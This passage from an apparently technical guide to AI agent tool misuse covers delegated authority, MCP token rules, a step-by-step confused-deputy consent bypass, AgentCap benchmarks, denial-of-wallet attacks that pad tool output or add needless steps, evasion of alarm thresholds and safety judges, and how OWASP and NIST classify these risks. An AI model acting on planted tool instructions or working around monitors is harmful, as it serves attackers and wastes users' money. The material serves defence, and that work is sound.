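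That works when the shop controls the tool. For an outside service, the agent can use a delegated token, which records that the agent is acting for a particular user. OAuth supports this through token exchange, in which software presents the user's token and receives a new one for use further along the chain. The service can then allow only what both the user and the agent have permission to do. In the salary example, the service would identify the employee from the token and refuse the query.

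Token exchange leaves OAuth's permissions as coarse as before. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that can add details of a specific transaction, but someone still has to translate an instruction such as "summarise my invoices" into those details.

When agents delegate to other agents, each new token should grant no more authority than the one before it. Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program that issues such tokens and checks them at every call. They simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker controlled a sub-agent in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. With one shared credential, the sub-agent could take all of them. With the broker, it could take an average of 1.5, exactly those its assigned task covered. The size of this gap depends on the size of the simulated environment, so the more useful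 finding is that the broker keeps the sub-agent's reach from growing with the system.

In the invoice example, the payment would fail if the orchestrator passed on only a read-only token and the finance agent had no payment key of its own. With its own key, the finance agent could ignore the token. This is harder to guarantee when the two agents belong to different companies. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that interactions across organisations can produce failures that no single organisation's controls cover.

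### Why an MCP server must not pass a token on

Suppose the shop's agent connects through MCP to a parcel-tracking server, which gets its information from a courier. The agent's client must request a token that names the tracking server as its destination, and the server must check that the token is meant for it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) prohibits the server from sending that token on to the courier. The server needs a separate token for the courier, issued by the courier's authorization system.

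Passing the token on would be simpler, but the courier would then have to accept tokens meant for the tracking server. Anyone with such a token could go straight to the courier and bypass the tracking server's limits and checks. A thief who stole the token from one service could use it at the other. The courier might also assume that the tracking server had already checked the token, and the request could appear under the wrong party in the courier's logs, which would make an investigation harder.

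Model Context Protocol guidance uses "confused deputy" mainly for a narrower attack on proxy servers, which connect many clients to an outside service under one shared identity. It works like this:

1. A user approves the proxy's access to the outside service, which saves a cookie in the user's browser to remember the approval.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and sends the user a link.
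3. When the user opens the link, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
4. The proxy sends a login code to the attacker, who exchanges it for access to the user's account.

To prevent this attack, the proxy must ask for the user's consent for each new client. The attack doesn't depend on a language model making a mistake, and preventing it does not prevent the salary query. A server can follow every MCP rule about tokens and still return Tom's orders to Priya, because the shop's token is valid and names the right server.

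Dantuluri and Sundi conclude that MCP's rules partially protect against stolen tokens, but don't require permissions to narrow as one agent delegates to another, or the chain of delegation to be recorded. They also cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, which found that more than 40% offered tools with no authentication. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

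### AgentCap: a permit for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies Hardy's idea to individual tool calls. Its system, AgentCap, gives the agent no lasting authority over its tools. The agent must obtain a signed token for each call the model proposes.

The model states a purpose for the call, such as paying a bill. A policy engine, which contains no language model, then checks seven conditions:

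- AgentCap hasn't suspended the agent.
- The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
- Protected arguments have an acceptable source.
- The policy permits the stated purpose for this tool.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds tokens for any required earlier steps.
- The new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination of permissions.

If all seven conditions hold, the engine issues a token for that action, resource and session. A second program checks the token before the tool runs. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, and the agent must first get permission to check the balance.

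The check on sources provides much of the protection against injected instructions. It rejects a payment recipient whose name appears only in an untrusted document but accepts one that the user typed. The check wouldn't stop Priya from asking about Tom, because AgentCap's tests treat the user's request as trusted. The shop would still need a rule restricting each customer to their own orders.

In AgentCap, an agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session. The new token covers the same action and resource, can't last longer or allow more calls than the original, and must allow fewer further delegations. In small scenario tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

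The main tests used AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another benchmark of injection attacks on agents with tools. Attack success again means that the agent completed the attacker's action:

| Model and benchmark | Attack success, no protection | Attack success, AgentCap | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
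| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 points |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 11.95% | 0% | 2.0 points |

The last column shows results for tasks with no attack. On AgentDojo, 7.2 points equals seven of the 97 tasks. Each test ran only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Some of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The others used arguments that the policy didn't protect, or values from a field that it hadn't marked as untrusted. So the protection depends on how good the policy is. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote theirs from the benchmark's tools and task descriptions before running the tests. A shop can't list its customers' requests in advance, so its policy would probably fit those requests less well. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also didn't test attackers who adapt to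 AgentCap.

The AgentCap paper compares AgentCap with Progent, which uses per-call rules written by a language model. The two systems had similar attack success rates with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, but the agent completed 76 of the 97 ordinary tasks with AgentCap, 66 with Progent and 79 with no protection. Progent's rules often rejected legitimate values that the model hadn't anticipated. In the original Progent paper, Shi and colleagues had found little loss in task completion. The new comparison comes from a competing team, but it points to an advantage of writing the policy by hand, at least where someone has the time to do it.

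### Signals of borrowed authority

The clearest sign of this failure is a mismatch between the person asking and the owner of the record. Software can detect this only if the log identifies both. The entry "support agent opened order 5521" looks like normal work, while "support agent opened Tom's order for Priya" is suspicious. Some mismatches are legitimate, such as a manager reading a colleague's file, so the alarm should depend on whether the person asking has permission to see the record, not just on whether the names differ.

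The warning sign of injected instructions is an important value, such as a recipient's address, that no trusted source contains. Tracing where each value came from can reveal such a value.

Repeated refusals can also be a sign that someone is looking for a gap. AgentCap lowers an agent's trust score by 30% after each refusal or abnormal result. Three of these take the score from its default of 0.8 to 0.274, and the agent loses all access. A single refusal leaves it at 0.56, below the 0.8 that the sample policy requires for payments, and by the paper's formula it would take 79 normal calls to get back to 0.8. An attacker could perhaps stop an agent from making payments by provoking one refusal. A shop might do better to alert a member of staff instead.

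### Permitted calls that are still mistaken

An authorized call may still not be what the user wanted. Priya's 12p refund would pass all five of ScopeGate's checks. The order is hers, the amount is below the ceiling, and the shop's code has supplied the key. The mistaken cancellation of order 5512 would also pass if customers are allowed to cancel their own orders.

Siu and colleagues address this with a separate requirement that each action must serve the user's task. Whether an action does so depends on the meaning of the request, which a table of permissions doesn't contain. They define the requirement as an ideal test that real systems can only approximate, for example by using a second language model as a judge. That judge can also misread Priya's message.

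Individually permitted calls can also do harm in combination. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and permission to send email, but not permission to email the file's contents to an outsider. AgentCap can forbid pairs of permissions that the developer has thought of. Rules are much harder to write for conclusions that the agent draws from several sources. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of an assistant that combines a calendar, location data, emails and contacts and infers a relationship that none of them discloses.

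ScopeGate can also miss repeated refunds, because it checks that a refund has an idempotency key but not whether the agent has already made the same refund under a different key.

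## Running up calls, tokens and cost

Each of the 400 attempts at Priya's refund could pass every check described so far, because each uses the right tool and the right amount for her own order. Software can detect resource exhaustion, which OWASP lists as "unbounded consumption", only by adding the calls together. The agent may use up model tokens, money, time or the capacity of the service it calls.

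### Five ways to run up a bill

| Mechanism | Example in the shop | What it mainly uses up |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated identical calls | The agent checks every few seconds whether a courier has collected a parcel | Tokens, because the model rereads the conversation at each check |
| Retries after errors | A refund times out and the agent tries again 400 times | The payment service's capacity, then tokens |
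| Two agents answering each other | The shop's agent thanks the courier's agent, which thanks it back | Time and tokens, with no natural end |
| Fan-out to sub-agents | An agent reviewing 500 complaints starts a sub-agent for each | Money, very quickly, because the sub-agents run at once |
| Oversized tool results | `search_orders` returns ten years of orders instead of one | Tokens and space in the model's context |

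An agent can use more tokens waiting than working. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* describes a mode of OpenAI's coding agent that restarted the model 0.03 seconds after each turn, so an agent waiting for something to finish kept checking on it. In Relux Works' archive of 3,808 sessions, the 52 that used this mode consumed half of all input tokens (the text the model reads). Some of those sessions were probably long for good reasons, but a tool that replies only when the status changes would avoid the repeated checks.

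Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry a failed request. If the model makes three attempts, the runtime calls the payment tool three times per attempt, and the tool tries the payment service three times per call, the service receives 27 requests. If the service was failing because it was overloaded, the extra requests may make the problem worse.

A loop between agents can run for a very long time at little cost. In a test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents replied to each other for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, fewer than many ordinary tasks use. Someone checking the monthly bill might never notice a loop this slow. The agents in that study also responded to harmless requests by starting background jobs with no end condition.

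### The cost of rereading

At every step the model reads the whole conversation again, including all earlier tool results. Let *P* be the number of tokens at the start, *T* the number added by each call and *N* the number of calls. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total input as

*N* × *P* + *T* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2

When an agent resends its full history with every call, the model rereads the tokens added by earlier calls, and the total reread grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. If the history starts at 5,000 tokens and each call adds 1,000, the model reads 95,000 tokens over 10 calls and 5.45 million over 100. At a fixed price per input token, the input for 100 calls therefore costs about 57 times as much as the input for 10.

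Providers can reduce this through caching: they store their processing of the unchanged beginning of a conversation and charge less to reuse it. Suppose new input costs £2 per million tokens, cached input costs a tenth of that, and storing the cache is free:

| Calls | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95,000 | 19p | 4p |
| 100 | 5,450,000 | £10.90 | £1.28 |

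Caching cuts the cost of the 100-call task by 88%, but that task still costs about 29 times as much as the 10-call one. Caching doesn't reduce the number of tokens the model processes, so the context still fills up.

The other approach is to trim the history. If the software keeps only the last ten results, the model reads at most 15,000 tokens per call and about 1.45 million over 100 calls. But trimming can raise the cost when combined with caching. Dropping the oldest result before each call changes the text near the beginning, and the provider can't reuse its cache beyond that point. At the prices above, the trimmed task would cost about £1.93, compared with £1.28 for keeping everything. Trimming occasionally in large batches lets the provider reuse the cache between trims.

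Trimming old results can also remove something the agent needs. Zhang and colleagues ran tasks on two providers in three ways: keeping every result, replacing old results with a short marker, or replacing them with summaries written by ordinary code. On tasks that repeated their important facts, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the other two methods. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded only 2 times out of 12 on each provider with markers, but 10 and 11 times with summaries. The summary code was designed for the test's tasks, so it would probably work less well on messier records.

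The formula also applies to Priya's refund. If each of the 400 attempts adds only 200 tokens, the model reads about 18 million tokens in total. Without caching, that costs about £36 for a £12 refund. If the runtime had made the retries itself and reported only the final result, the model would have read the conversation just one more time.

One oversized result has a similar effect. If the first of 100 calls returns 50,000 tokens too many, the agent rereads them on each of the next 99 calls, adding 4.95 million tokens to the total. Fan-out to sub-agents can raise or lower the total. Ten sub-agents making ten calls each, all starting from 5,000 tokens, read 950,000 tokens in total, compared with 5.45 million for one agent making all 100 calls. The saving disappears if the sub-agents duplicate each other's work or start sub-agents of their own.

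### Runaways without an attacker

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial-services company had given an agent access to its billing databases to resolve anomalies. The tool for formatting records failed on a corrupted empty value in one record, and the agent kept trying to correct the problem. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions. The account is second-hand and doesn't name the company, so the details deserve some caution.

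Smaller cases are better documented. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed overruns from public issue trackers, each with a quotation from the people involved. One user of Anthropic's Claude Code spent $235 in four days while the agent was stuck in a loop condensing its own history. The largest loss was about $2,150. Khan also catalogued 47 related complaints and requests. Retry loops were the most common cause, accounting for 27 of the 110 total entries. Khan looked for projects where overruns had occurred, so the collection shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

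Even an attentive owner may discover an agent's overspending late. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent* that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, was at dinner when he discovered that an agent had wasted $1,000 in tokens over a weekend.

### Attacks that leave the answer correct

In a denial-of-wallet attack, an attacker makes a victim pay for useless computation. The attacker often wants the task to succeed, because a user who gets the right answer has less reason to investigate.

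In an early version of this attack, *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and Naseh, 2025) planted decoy problems in material a model would retrieve while answering a question. The model still answered correctly, but it also worked on the decoys, which lengthened its reasoning. The extra cost came from these reasoning tokens, which the provider often hides from the user.

Attacks on tools can go further because they add steps as well as text. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) altered only the text of tool servers, so that a tool required a long series of unnecessary steps before returning its usual result. The study tested six models on two collections of simple tasks, using a simulated agent. *Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) put a similar procedure into a third-party skill, an installable package of instructions and code, and ran it in the agent software OpenClaw with three commercial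 models. Zhang and colleagues instead assumed that an attacker had taken control of a remote tool the victim had already approved. The tool's results contained padding and prompted the agent to request more.

| Attack | What grew | By how much | Did the task still succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Reasoning tokens | 12, 13 and 46 times on three question sets | Answers stayed correct |
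| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens | 65 to 658 times | In 76–96% of attacked runs, against 84–100% normally |
| Dong and Lu | Input tokens | 2.7 to 16.4 times | In eight of nine model and attack settings |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens, relative to the first call | Up to 14,293 times | Not measured in the main test |

The factors aren't comparable because each paper divides by a different baseline. Zhang and colleagues divide the input for the whole session by the input for its first call. By that measure, the harmless 100-call task in the previous calculation has a factor of 1,090. The 658-fold increase in Zhou and colleagues' results started from an average of only 87 tokens. Dong and Lu's figures are the smallest but probably the most realistic, since they come from complete agent software and compare an attacked request with a normal one.

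In Zhang and colleagues' test, the average attacked session cost $0.82 at list prices, and the average normal one cost $0.014. A shop with 1,000 sessions a day would pay $820 if all of them were attacked, instead of $14. The normal sessions involved a different task, so the attack may not account for the whole gap.

Zhang and colleagues isolated the mechanism better in a smaller experiment. They added 400 tokens of padding to a tool's results while leaving the user's task and the tool's description unchanged. When every result was padded, the fourth model call read 1,214 extra tokens, the padding from three results. All eight sessions completed the task, including two in which the software removed the padding before the model could read it again.

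Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the chain of calls grew and the final answer was still right. The attack's success rate was 2 to 19 percentage points below the normal task success rate, depending on the model and task collection. So the attack lowers accuracy somewhat, but usually not enough for a user to notice from a few answers.

Checks on the final answer miss the attack because the answer itself is fine. Checking each step also tends to fail, because every step looks like part of a legitimate procedure, and real services sometimes require several rounds of verification. Zhou and colleagues gave complete records of the runs to two safety-judging models and also asked the agent's own model to watch for suspicious behaviour. Each flagged fewer than 3% of attacks. Dong and Lu point out that what the user sees depends on the product: a chat window may list every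 tool call, a terminal may show only "Thinking…", and a scheduled job may show nothing until the bill arrives.

On shared machines, Zhou and colleagues' attack also cut the speed of other people's normal requests by about half. *OTora* (2026) describes attacks meant to delay an agent rather than run up its bill. They prolong the agent's reasoning and tool use until it misses a deadline, even though its answer is right.

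### Signals of a runaway

The simplest signal is an agent repeatedly calling the same tool with the same arguments. Software can compare each call with the last few and raise an alarm after, say, three matches. Some repetition is legitimate, such as checking a parcel's status once an hour, so the time between calls matters too. This signal won't catch the tool attacks above, because their calls change slightly at each step.

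Spending without progress is harder to disguise. If the agent has made 20 calls and no order, refund or file has changed, something may be wrong. Research tasks can run for a long time without changing anything, so the software should check whether they are finding new information. An agent could still pass that check if a tool returned a new page of made-up results on each call.

A third signal is a number of calls far above normal for the task. If refunds usually take three to six calls, the shop could set an alarm at 20. The shop needs a separate baseline for each kind of task, because 20 calls might be normal for tracing a lost parcel.

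Software can also watch how quickly the model's input grows. Zhang and colleagues set an alarm to go off when the input grew by more than 10,000 tokens between two calls, or by a smaller amount that was large relative to the first call. The alarm went off in 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs. Without it, their other limits took two to four turns longer to stop five of the six kinds of attack. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay just below it, as the researchers did with a jump of 9,999 tokens. In that case, only a limit on the total will stop the session.

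### Ceilings, breakers and keys

Limiting one resource does not reliably limit another. Khan set a budget of about half a cent and tested several popular agent frameworks that limit the number of turns. With one provider's model, spending reached almost 14 times the budget because the limit didn't account for the cost of each turn. Such a tiny budget exaggerates the effect, but an agent that makes ten very long calls can easily cost more than one that makes 50 short ones. The shop needs separate limits on calls, tokens, time and money.

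Software also has to check a spending limit before each call. If it only adds up the cost afterwards, it allows one call too many, which matters when calls are expensive. Khan's alternative reserves the estimated cost in advance and refuses the call if the budget can't cover it. By default, it reserves four to six times the actual cost, so it can refuse calls that the budget would have covered. It is less reliable for reasoning models, whose hidden tokens may exceed the developer's output limit.

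Sub-agents can also overspend a shared budget when several of them check it at the same moment. In Khan's test, every such check passed, and together the sub-agents overspent in all 30 trials. With a counter that handled one check at a time, they never overspent. *Agent Contracts* (2026) divides a parent agent's budget among its sub-agents so that their shares can't add up to more than the total.

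The usual control on retries is exponential backoff, which doubles the wait after each failure. An agent that retries every second does so 3,600 times in an hour, while one that starts with a one-second wait and doubles it each time retries 11 times. A small random variation in the wait, called jitter, keeps many agents from retrying at the same instant. AWS's *Tool integration and management practices* warns against using one retry policy for every tool, because the agent then sends too many requests to services that have failed permanently and gives up too soon on those with a brief fault.

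A circuit breaker stops all calls to a service that keeps failing. After five failures in a row, for example, the runtime might block refund calls for a minute, then let one through as a test. If that call succeeds, the runtime lifts the block. While refunds are blocked, the agent should tell Priya that hers is delayed, or pass her to staff, instead of looking for another way to pay her.

Quotas for each principal keep one customer from using up everyone's budget. The shop could cap each logged-in customer's daily model spending, so that a runaway chat with Priya doesn't shut down support for Tom. Quotas are less effective where anyone can open an account, since an attacker can open hundreds.

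Even with these controls, repeating a payment that might already have gone through is safe only with an idempotency key that stays the same across retries. The shop's code, rather than the model, can build the key from the order and the item, so that "refund the mug on order 5512" always produces the same key. This also blocks a duplicate refund if the agent requests it again an hour later with no record of the first. Many email services may have no equivalent, so the runtime should keep its own record of sent messages to avoid sending Priya 400 confirmations of the same refund.

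Few developers seem to put such controls in their tool code. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen MCP repositories and found a relevant safeguard in 17, only one of which limited cost. Some may have limits in settings that the code doesn't show. The researchers reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python software kit, who replied that the application running the agent should limit what goes back into the model's context, which would leave the job to the shop's own developer.

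Caps limit the loss but don't necessarily stop an attack. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, most models still followed the attacker's procedure under tight caps, and the attack used as much of the allowance as it could. A cap of £1 per chat still lets an attacker waste up to £1 in every chat.

### Tasks that run all day

A fixed limit on calls can stop a legitimate long task as well as a runaway one. A coding agent that makes a call every 30 seconds for 24 hours makes 2,880 calls. The loosest of Zhang and colleagues' three presets allows 30 calls, which that agent would use up in 15 minutes.

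Even short tasks can exceed a strict limit. The researchers' middle preset allowed five tool-using turns in a row, and it interrupted all 60 of the legitimate 8-to-12-step tasks tested. When they applied the turn limit only if the model's input was also growing suspiciously, that limit interrupted none of the tasks. The full set of controls still stopped all 41 recorded attacks, but recordings couldn't adapt to the new rule. The separate money limit still cut off 7 of the 60 tasks.

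Another option is to release the budget in stages. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent $0.10 at first and up to $0.16 once ordinary software confirmed that it had reached certain milestones. The agent finished 22 of 24 tasks, compared with 13 under a fixed $0.10 limit. The staged budget was also larger, so the test doesn't show that the milestones helped. It does show that a badly placed limit can waste work, since the fixed limit interrupted nine tasks after the agent had completed nine of the ten milestones in each.

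The software running the agent has to verify milestones itself, because an agent stuck in a loop may report progress it hasn't made. This is feasible when the task is to write a program that must pass a list of tests, but much harder for an open-ended investigation.

For day-long tasks, an hourly spending limit is probably more useful than a limit on the total alone. If a task should cost about £240 over 24 hours, a total limit of £300 would let a loop spend all of it in a few minutes. A limit of £20 an hour would stop the loop early and still allow the normal £10 an hour. The accounting agent that spent $50,000 in under an hour would have hit almost any hourly limit. When an agent reaches a limit, the runtime should save the agent's work and ask someone whether to continue, so that a mistaken stop only delays the task and doesn't lose the day's work.

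## How OWASP and NIST classify tool failures

Developers who have to report a tool failure to an auditor or a large customer must often use someone else's categories. The best-known ones come from OWASP. They aren't legally binding, but auditors and business customers treat them as a baseline, according to Respan, which sells security testing for agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a second set. Both organisations wrote their categories for whole applications rather than single tool calls, so some of the five classes of tool misuse match an entry closely and others match almost nothing.

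### The ten risks in OWASP's 2026 list

OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August 2026 ("LLM" stands for large language model). These are the ten entries, with their ranks in the 2025 edition:

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that makes the model behave in ways the developer didn't intend |
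| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data reaching a place nobody authorized |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Damaging actions made possible by too many functions, permissions or unsupervised decisions |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Models, data and platforms from outside that are unsafe or not what they claim to be |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Tampering with what a model learns from or retrieves |
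| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use of the model, including attacks on the owner's budget |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong output that looks credible enough for people or software to act on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Leaks of instructions, tool schemas and other text that users shouldn't see |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the similarity search that decides what a model reads |
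| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Passing the model's output to other software without adequate checks |

Unbounded consumption rose four places, the most of any entry, and excessive agency rose three. Votes and incident data both supported the higher rank for excessive agency, but Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes the rise of unbounded consumption to the votes, because practitioners could now see the cost on their invoices.

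The text on excessive agency changed little between the two editions. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, concludes that a previously described risk had begun to appear in practice. That seems right, but a higher rank doesn't show that each agent has become more dangerous. More companies now run agents, which would produce more incidents even if the risk per agent had stayed the same.

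A risk can fall in rank without shrinking. Improper output handling fell from fifth to last even though OWASP widened the entry to cover more kinds of output. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the entry dropped because the risks above it had become more urgent.

The eighth entry used to cover only the system prompt, but now includes the schemas of the tools that an agent can call. A customer who got the shop's agent to reveal its definition of `issue_refund` would learn that leaving out the amount refunds the whole order. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP's advice to assume that people can discover hidden context and to treat none of it as secret. The shop should therefore enforce its refund limits in code, where knowing about them doesn't help anyone get round them.

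The numbering has also changed. LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition but means unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition. A developer reading an old audit finding marked "LLM06" could look for a runaway loop when the problem was a key with too many permissions, so Respan advises recording the edition with every identifier.

OWASP's first list, in 2023, had an entry devoted to tools, called "insecure plugin design". Later editions split it between excessive agency, which covers what a tool may do, and supply chain, which covers where the tool came from. The split makes sense for security, but an accidental flaw in a tool's design, such as an amount field not labelled as pence, fits neither category.

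### How votes and incidents produced the ranking

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. According to ReversingLabs, the project built classifiers to process the records, and 6,639 of them (86%) contained enough detail to sort into categories. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that this was the first year with enough data to influence the result.

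A simplified calculation shows what a quarter can do. Suppose the final order depended on

0.75 × (rank by votes) + 0.25 × (rank by incidents)

A risk ranked ninth by votes and first by incidents would score 7, so the incident data could raise it by about two places. One ranked first by votes and eleventh by incidents would score 3.5, behind a risk ranked second on both. Yet prompt injection, which would have fallen out of the top ten on incidents alone, stayed ahead of sensitive information disclosure, whose vote and incident rankings agreed. OWASP therefore presumably combined scores of some kind rather than ranks, and prompt injection must have had a large lead among voters.

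OWASP attributes prompt injection's low count to a "defense effect," meaning that few successful attacks reach a public database because teams work hard to stop them. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried, or if victims rarely discovered that a hidden instruction had caused the damage. Records of blocked attempts would help separate these explanations.

Misinformation had the widest gap in the other direction, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record. Mend.io concludes that the most expensive failures are those with no attacker, in which the model was wrong and something else relied on it. The data supports only part of that conclusion, because incident counts measure frequency, not cost.

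The incident record is also a poor guide to how common each of the five classes of tool failure is. A shop that refunds 12p instead of £12 will correct the payment and perhaps fix its tool, but it has little reason to file a public vulnerability report. Khan found dozens of spending overruns by searching projects' issue trackers, where developers report ordinary faults. These ordinary faults probably make up a much larger share of tool failures than of OWASP's 7,714 records.

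### The separate list for agents

OWASP published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The 2026 edition of its older LLM list describes how the two lists differ in scope. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers models used as components inside an application, while the agentic list covers models that act by calling tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems.

The agentic list has its own numbering, with the prefix ASI:

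1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse and exploitation
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure communication between agents
8. Cascading failures
9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. Rogue agents

The second and third entries are the most relevant. Tool misuse (ASI02) applies when an agent stays within its permissions but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way. OWASP's examples include deleting valuable data and calling an expensive service too often. Either an attack or an ambiguous instruction can cause it. The £60 refund for Priya's mug fits this category because the agent had permission to issue it and the tool worked properly.

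Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) concerns whose permissions an agent uses and how it got them. The category includes cases where one agent inherits another's permissions without narrowing, and its description mentions confused deputies by name. The finance agent that paid an invoice because of emailed instructions to another agent fits this category. The search that showed Tom's orders to Priya fits less exactly, because it involved no second agent and no transfer of the shop's key.

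In the LLM list, the same failure can fall under different headings depending on its cause. The Japanese column quotes an example from the prompt injection entry in which an attacker plants text in a support ticket or issue tracker. The user's model reads the text and uses its own stronger credentials to copy private code or dump a database. The model is a confused deputy here because the attacker couldn't have done this directly. But Priya got Tom's orders with an ordinary question, so her case would appear under sensitive information disclosure, or under excessive agency if the reviewer blamed the broad key. Two teams could fix the same missing check and record it under different risks.

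The shop's agent needs both lists because it is part of an ordinary support application and can also issue refunds. Mend.io suggests asking whether a system can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can change. By these criteria, the agentic list would apply to the shop's agent because of the refunds, however simple its software is.

### NIST's generative AI profile

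NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, known as AI 600-1, dates from July 2024. It adapts NIST's general framework for managing AI risks to systems that generate text, images and other content. Organisations can choose whether to follow it. It names twelve risks:

- access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
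- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which includes people relying too much on a system
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration

Most of these concern what a model produces or how people use it. NIST defines confabulation, for example, as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. The definition fits an agent that tells Priya her teapot will arrive on Thursday without looking anything up. It fits a mistaken refund less well, because a refund is an action and not a statement.

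Of the risks NIST lists, information security comes closest to tool misuse. NIST describes direct and indirect prompt injection under this heading and notes that researchers had already used the indirect kind to steal data and run malicious code. The risk also includes attacks on a system's availability, which covers part of resource exhaustion, but it doesn't obviously include an agent that wastes money while the service keeps running normally.

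Value chain and component integration covers parts that come from other organisations. NIST is concerned that a developer may not know where these parts came from or whether anyone has vetted their suppliers. This applies to the shop's decision to connect its agent to an outside parcel-tracking server, but much less to a tool that the shop wrote itself and described badly.

The profile also suggests more than 200 actions, a few of which are useful for agents. One is to test a system with simulated attacks, including prompt injection and "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a model use as much computation as possible. Others are to assess suppliers, plan for the failure of outside services, and set criteria for switching a system off. The shop could, for example, stop the agent after a set number of failed refunds and have staff take over.

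AI 600-1 came out before most agents were deployed, about four months before Anthropic introduced MCP. A typical application at the time returned text for a person to read, which explains why none of the profile's twelve risks covers the permissions an agent holds. A company can follow the profile carefully and still give its support agent access to every payment.

### NIST's later work on agents

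NIST has since addressed tools directly. In August 2025 it published taxonomies of agent tools, one of which is a grid that sets a tool's permissions against whether its environment is trusted. Here is a simplified version with examples from the shop:

| | Trusted environment | Untrusted environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Read** | Look up a price in the shop's own catalogue | Read a courier's web page |
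| **Write** | Change a stock record | Post a reply on a public review site |

A developer can place a tool in this grid before an agent runs. Reading from an untrusted source may bring in hostile instructions, and a tool that writes can cause lasting harm. An agent that can do both needs the most care, even if it does them with separate tools. If an agent reads the courier's page and can also change stock records, whoever wrote the page may be able to change those records through the agent.

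Trusted and untrusted data are harder to separate than they appear in the grid. Customers write the gift messages in the shop's order database, so its contents aren't all trustworthy even though the shop runs it. A tool that returned only order numbers and prices would be safer than one that returned the whole record.

The grid also classifies tools, not individual calls. `issue_refund` stays in the same cell whether the agent sends Priya 12p, £12 or £60, so the shop can use the grid to decide which tools need strict checks but not to identify which refund went wrong.

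NIST followed this with AI 800-5 (2026), a summary of public comments on agent security. It is useful for learning what developers and security companies worry about, but it doesn't set requirements. The draft SP 2400-102, from November 2026, includes an index of attacks on agents. Such an index would naturally cover injected instructions and stolen permissions, but not ordinary mistakes such as the 12p refund, which involved no attacker.

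NIST's control overlays are the project most likely to affect a developer's daily work. An overlay selects controls from NIST's general catalogue of security controls and adapts them to a particular kind of system. NIST proposed separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents in August 2025, and renamed the project COSIS in October 2026. Because overlays cover safeguards such as access limits and logging, they can help with failures that NIST's list of risks doesn't name. Drafts can change, so a company should check that an overlay is final before writing it into a contract.

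### Where the five classes fit

The table below compares the five classes with both OWASP lists and AI 600-1. The grades are judgements based on what each entry covers, and a reviewer could reasonably move some of them up or down by one.

| Failure class | OWASP LLM list, 2026 | OWASP agentic list, 2025 | NIST AI 600-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | **Weak:** misinformation; excessive agency if the agent didn't need the tool | **Partial:** tool misuse | **Weak:** confabulation |
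| Wrong arguments | **Weak:** misinformation; improper output handling if the value is dangerous | **Partial:** tool misuse | **Weak:** confabulation |
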